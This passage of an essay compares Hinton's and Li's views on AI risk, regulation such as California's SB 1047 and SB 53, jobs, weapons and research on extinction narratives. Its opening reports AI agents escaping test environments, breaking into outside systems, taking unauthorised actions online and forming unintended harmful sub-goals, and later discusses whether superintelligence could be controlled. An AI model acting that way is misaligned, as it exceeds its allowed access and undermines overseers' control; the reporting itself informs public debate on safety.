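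Some of this depends on a company's account of its own products. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But isolation doesn't cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed more hacks in late September, some of which took place after it had added safeguards.

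None of this tests Hinton's premise that a much smarter system would win a contest for control. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and nobody was trying to stop them. They also did not seek power once it stopped being useful for the exercise. But the earlier premises are now better supported. Capable agents do form harmful sub-goals that nobody intended, and engineers now have to deal with this at work. That makes it hard to maintain that the subject belongs mainly to academics and think tanks.

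### Mothers and babies

Hinton's remedy has changed more than his argument. In Toronto he wanted machines that would never seek control. He said much the same on a New Yorker podcast, where he hoped smart young people would work out whether this was possible. By August 2025 he seemed to have given up on keeping people in charge. He said at Ai4 that technology companies wanted humans to stay dominant over submissive machines. "That's not going to work," he said, because the machines would be much smarter and would find ways around it.

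Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. A mother is much more intelligent than her baby, but the baby gets its way because evolution has made her care about it. He called this the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He told Zhao in late 2025 that he had held the view for only a few months, and added that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. He repeated the proposal on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to a TechCentral column.

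In this proposal, Hinton accepted that machines will have power and tried to change what they use it for. He also addressed the worry that a superintelligence would rewrite its own instincts. He argued that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is reasonable, since something that really cares about a person has no reason to want to stop caring. But it helps only if engineers can first make the AI care in the right way, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how they could. Even then, keeping the instinct in most of them may not be enough if a single exception could cause a disaster.

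Li spoke at the same conference the next day and told CNN that she respectfully disagreed. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said, and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. She said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to do so. As Egan reports it, she was objecting more to the future Hinton described than to his reasons for expecting it. A well-loved baby is safe but makes no decisions, so most people would probably prefer Li's future. But Hinton's point is that her future may not be possible, and wanting to keep control doesn't show that people can.

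### Ten per cent, 20 per cent or one

After the Toronto conversation, Hinton began estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades (Protothema, *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI*, 2024). In 2025 he gave CBS the same range for the chance of AI taking over, and called it a "wild guess". He was more confident only that the probability was between 1% and 99%, according to Fortune. In an interview that June, he said that nobody knows how to estimate it. He called two positions extreme: LeCun's view that people will always stay in control, and AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone (transcript in The Singju Post).

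A rough calculation shows why reasonable people can end up so far apart. The numbers below are invented, and each assumes that the previous step has happened:

chance that people build superintelligence × chance that it seeks control × chance that people can't stop it = chance of a takeover

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

This gives 16%, which is within Hinton's range. If someone accepts the first two numbers but shares Li's confidence in guardrails and sets the last at 0.05, the result falls to 2%. Nobody has good evidence for that last number, because nobody has yet tried to restrain a superintelligence.

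In October 2026, Hinton seemed to lower his estimate sharply. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an El País interview by Alpañés (2026), he puts the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%, and the headline quotes him saying "I'm not a doomer." He may have been separating destruction from a takeover that people survive, a distinction that reports of his earlier figures often blur. Or he may have been speaking loosely, since he had already called his estimate a guess.

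Hinton's other statements that autumn suggest he was still worried. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In November he told Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, that people might turn out to have been better off without AI, and warned of a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. At that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

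Li has become more critical of how people talk about the danger. She and Hinton shared a stage again at Ai4 in August 2026, with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Hinton called the recent escapes from test environments "scary". Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Li acknowledged the security risks but asked for "science, not science fiction", insisted that AI is a tool, and said that fear doesn't help policymakers make rational policy. She brought up nuclear physics again, this time as a possible model for AI, because physicists publish most of their science openly while governments tightly control uranium.

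Li also blamed her own field. In an interview with Bloomberg that month, she said that technologists had not communicated well enough with the public, and she wanted the United States to demonstrate AI's economic value instead of letting fear dominate the discussion, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教母"李飞飞罕见发声* (2026). *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), another Chinese account of the interview, discusses her criticism of Silicon Valley alongside companies that warn of extinction while building stronger models faster.

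Li has a point about tone, but a calmer tone doesn't make the risk small. Even Hinton's 1%, applied to about eight billion people, gives an expected 80 million deaths. Li would need a further reason to rank extinction below other dangers at those odds, for example that nobody yet knows what work would reduce the risk, or that work on nearer harms would also reduce it.

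## Present harms and what to do about them

Hinton seems to have agreed with Li that the nearer dangers were more urgent than extinction, though the transcript garbles his words. Between them, the two had named job losses, disinformation, weapons and bias. Li added that universities and the rest of the public sector were falling far behind the companies.

### Jobs and dignity

Hinton feared that AI would destroy more jobs than it created and leave an underclass of unemployed people. Productivity would rise, but those who lost their jobs would not share the gains, so the rich would get richer and the poor poorer. He thought a basic income would not solve the problem of dignity, because many people, "including academics", want a job that makes them feel they are doing something important.

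Li agreed completely and put dignity at the centre of the debate. If people handle AI well, she argued, they can move from a "labor economy" to a "dignity economy", in which machines help them earn a living from their passion and expertise and they leave grinding work behind. As an example, she described a friend at Stanford Hospital who thanked her for ChatGPT because doctors there were using a GPT tool to write medical summaries, which gave them more time with patients. She thought blue-collar workers might see similar benefits.

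The example shows that AI can take over the dull part of a job, but it leaves open Hinton's question of who benefits. A hospital could give the saved hours to patients or employ fewer doctors. Doctors are also scarce, and the law protects their role, so their experience may be a poor guide for call-centre workers.

By late 2025, economists had found some damage to employment, but only in parts of the labour market. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. They found that employment in this group had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right, because young people entering a few occupations are too small a group to noticeably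 change the national figures. Neither study covers the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

### Fake news, battle robots and bias

Hinton mentioned fake news only in passing. Li said that everyone was watching the coming American election, and called for policy and more work on digital authentication, which lets people check where a picture or recording came from. Some of what she feared happened in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. People could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. So 2024 was less of an emergency than either speaker expected, though fakes have become easier to make since.

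Hinton was pessimistic about weapons. He said that all the big defence departments wanted "battle robots" and that nobody was going to stop them. He expected something like the Geneva Conventions only after some horrible wars, since countries had agreed to restrict chemical weapons only after using them. Li agreed that the danger was real but wanted people to start working on international partnerships and possible treaties straight away.

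The first half of Hinton's forecast has come true. In a podcast interview in late 2026, the writer Walter Isaacson asked Li about drones and autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Iran. Li had just become chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD, which had bought World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. She said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that any tool would stay out of military use, and that people would use AI in war as they had used stones, gunpowder and aeroplanes. When Isaacson asked whether technology companies should work with the military or withdraw, she declined to take a side.

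Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, calls this a shift from 2018, when Li was at Google and the company had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to analyse drone footage. Li said publicly that working on any project she thought would weaponise AI was deeply against her principles. But in internal emails she had backed the contract and urged colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement, so her position in 2018 was less firm than her public statement suggests. Predicting that armies will use AI is also compatible with wanting treaties to limit how they use it, and she told Isaacson that AI sometimes needs controls so that it doesn't hurt people unnecessarily. The clearer change is in emphasis, from asking for action in Toronto to stressing in 2026 how complicated the subject was.

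Hinton remembered bias only when Li began sorting his list, and she skipped it when she went through the others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises an international review, led by Bengio, that sorted AI's risks by how well researchers have documented them. The review found clear evidence of bias, as well as of scams, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. It found growing but unclear evidence for large-scale job losses and loss of control. Li had separated extinction from every other risk, but the review puts job losses in the same category as loss of control, the threat that worried Hinton most.

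### Who can afford to train a model

Li added an imbalance of power to the list. She said no American university could train a model like ChatGPT, and she doubted that all of them together had enough chips. Yet universities held unique data for curing cancer, fighting climate change and studying economics and law. She warned that without public investment, the country would "fail an entire generation". She saw the same imbalance in whom the government listened to, and thought ministers and legislators should hear from farming and education as well as from big technology companies and "celebrity startups".

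Li's remedy was a national research cloud of computers that the government would provide and academics would share. A bill to create one was before Congress, and her institute had helped lead the campaign for it. She also wanted governments to release data they already held on forest fires, wildlife, traffic and climate.

A graduate student from Guelph who worked on AI for agriculture asked what to do in the meantime, since he might lose control of his design if he trained it at a company. Hinton, apparently, told him to find an open-source foundation model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on his own data at a fraction of the original cost. Li called this pragmatic "for now". The approach works only as long as companies keep releasing such models, and it lets a university adapt a company's model but not build an alternative. When a Cohere employee asked how companies could help,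 someone on stage suggested money or H100s, the Nvidia chips then in high demand, and Li said they would take the H100s.

The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the research cloud in January 2024, partly with computing time that companies donated. California has its own plan, CalCompute. A 2025 state law set up a consortium to design a framework for a public computing cluster, with a report due by the start of 2027. Three years after Li called this urgent, California was still working out how to build its cluster. Li now works for a company that sells the chips used in such clusters.

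### Products or developers

Li warned governments to be careful about where they regulate along the chain from the developers who train foundation models to the businesses that turn them into products. She thought the most urgent place was "where rubber meets the road", when AI reaches people through medicine, food, finance or transport. She wanted governments to strengthen and update the regulators those fields already have, rather than waste time on an entirely new system that might turn out to be wrong.

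A good argument for this is that the same model can write a limerick or advise on a drug dose, and a medical regulator knows far more about drug doses than a new AI agency would. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a knife, which is much more dangerous on a playground.

But product regulators get involved late. Thousands of products may rely on one foundation model, so a fault in the model spreads to all of them, and the people who trained it are the ones who could find the fault early. Some of the worst misuse, such as a cyberattack, involves no regulated product. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, which food and transport regulators would not have been monitoring. These are reasons to add rules for developers, but they don't weaken Li's case for using existing agencies. Most of the argument since the Toronto conversation has been about what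 such rules should contain, and it has taken place in California, where Li lives.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as by attacking infrastructure or helping with biological weapons, and to take precautions. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, states that the bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute.

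Li opposed California's AI bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), an opinion piece for Fortune. She objected that it made a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused the model, although no developer can predict every use. She also argued that a compulsory "kill switch" to shut models down would make programmers hesitate to build on open models that might disappear, and that students would lose the models they learn from. Most alarmingly, she wrote, the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She didn't mention that it included a state version of her own research cloud.

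Hinton took the other side the next day. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. The bill required no licence or permission to release a model, and it let companies assess their own risks. The signatories complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. In a separate statement, Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth", which is slightly at odds with the letter's praise for the bill's light touch. Bengio (2024) also replied directly to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*.

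The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Li in an open letter that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, and did not require developers to foresee every use (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). The shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer still controlled, so it would not have deleted a model from a student's computer. Li admitted that academic models fell below the cost threshold, but argued that they would cross it if universities got the money she wanted for them. That is true, but a model that can help make a weapon is no safer because a university trained it. Her point about open models is harder to dismiss, since a company that fears a lawsuit may stop releasing them.

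Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li also had a commercial interest, because her company, World Labs, had just raised $230 million. But Hinton had money in AI companies too, and he still supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons close to what Li had said in Toronto. He wrote that the bill would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). He then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a study of what California should do.

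The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025. More than 20 people contributed, so it isn't a direct record of Li's opinions, but it goes well beyond her remarks in 2023. Li had used the atomic bomb to show how much must happen before a theory becomes a weapon. The report uses it to show that governments can act before a disaster, because "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to know it would do extensive harm. The report also describes how evidence for loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft. Li had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary, but the report treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary and recommends choosing each one to fit its purpose.

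The report's motto is "trust but verify": developers know their models best, so they should publish what they know, and outsiders should check it. Developers published little at the time. An index of their openness gave them an average of 31% for explaining how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. Some companies' terms of service threatened outside safety researchers with bans or legal action, and the report considers legal protection for such researchers. It keeps Li's idea of relying on existing agencies, which would receive reports of accidents and might not need new powers to deal with them.

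Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state must provide a way for companies and the public to report critical incidents. The law protects whistleblowers and penalises companies that break it. Li and her co-leads welcomed it as a move towards their principles.

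SB 53 doesn't address bias or deepfakes either, so their absence from SB 1047 probably didn't decide Li's view of that bill. Liability for misuse and the kill switch seem to have mattered more. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 has no kill switch and doesn't require outside audits. Without audits, the law does more to build trust than to verify what companies say, since the public learns mostly what companies publish and what employees dare to report.

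In September 2026, after briefing senators in Washington, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Some leading laboratories had backed a slowdown, which he called better than nothing but not enough. Ma reports that he wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He said the senators had responded to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, and that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

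Hinton's drug comparison implies stricter regulation than SB 1047 proposed. A company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, whereas the letter Hinton signed in 2024 argued in the bill's favour that it required no such permission. The comparison also brings him closer to Li's model in one respect, because the agency he cites is an existing regulator that judges products. Some states are moving towards outside checks. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois was considering annual audits, and in July 2026 it became the first state to require them of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

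### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

In 2023, others expressed Li's worry about exaggeration more sharply. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argued in *Scientific American* that speculation about the end of humanity draws attention away from harms people already suffer, and that this suits technology companies.

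The complaint depends on several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one at a time. One is that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Another is that the talk gives company leaders a platform to ask for self-regulation. That could well distract from present harms, but only if the leaders are prominent because of the talk of extinction, and they may not be.

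Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later versions, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

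The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reduce belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment that belief also rose slightly. In every group of the third and largest experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would make some effects look real:

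69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5 false alarms, if none of the effects existed

After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). It didn't reappear in the third experiment, but all 4,800 participants were American, so nobody repeated the test in Britain.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern than extinction does. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If so, the warnings can hardly be diverting much effort from other campaigns.

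A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a legislature has limited hearings, staff and money to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against one danger distracting individuals from the other, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

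California offers rough, mixed evidence on whether concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, along with bills on training data, watermarks for AI-generated content and digital replicas of dead performers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the others, so present harms did not lose out that year. But Li's expert report, which followed, concentrated on the most advanced models and left out work and the environmental effects of data centres. Li had called dignity at work the heart of the matter, but the report kept to what the governor had requested, as usually happens when an agenda is crowded.

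### The younger people

When Jacobs asked the speakers to explain their different moods, Hinton said he was pessimistic "because the pessimists are usually right". Li wasn't sure she was an optimist. She had arrived in a new country at 15 with no money and little English, which she thought had made her pragmatic. She said that people have a fighting chance of a better future if they do the right thing, and that she mostly felt urgency. After going through the catastrophic risks one by one, she said she now sounded more pessimistic to herself.

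Both found hope in younger people. Li taught introductory deep learning to 600 undergraduates every spring. She said they were quite different from the students of five years earlier, and now arrived wanting to discuss ethics, policy, privacy and bias as well as transformers. Hinton no longer taught undergraduates, but he saw the same change in junior professors. Two of Toronto's most brilliant had gone to Anthropic to work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, and Sutskever was working on it full time at OpenAI. Hinton thought he was unlikely to solve the problem himself, but he could encourage "these younger people around 40".

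Li described students who asked about the harms she ranked first, and Hinton described colleagues who were working on the one he feared most. Whether such people can change much also depends on where they work. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the alignment team he had helped to lead. He started a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month.
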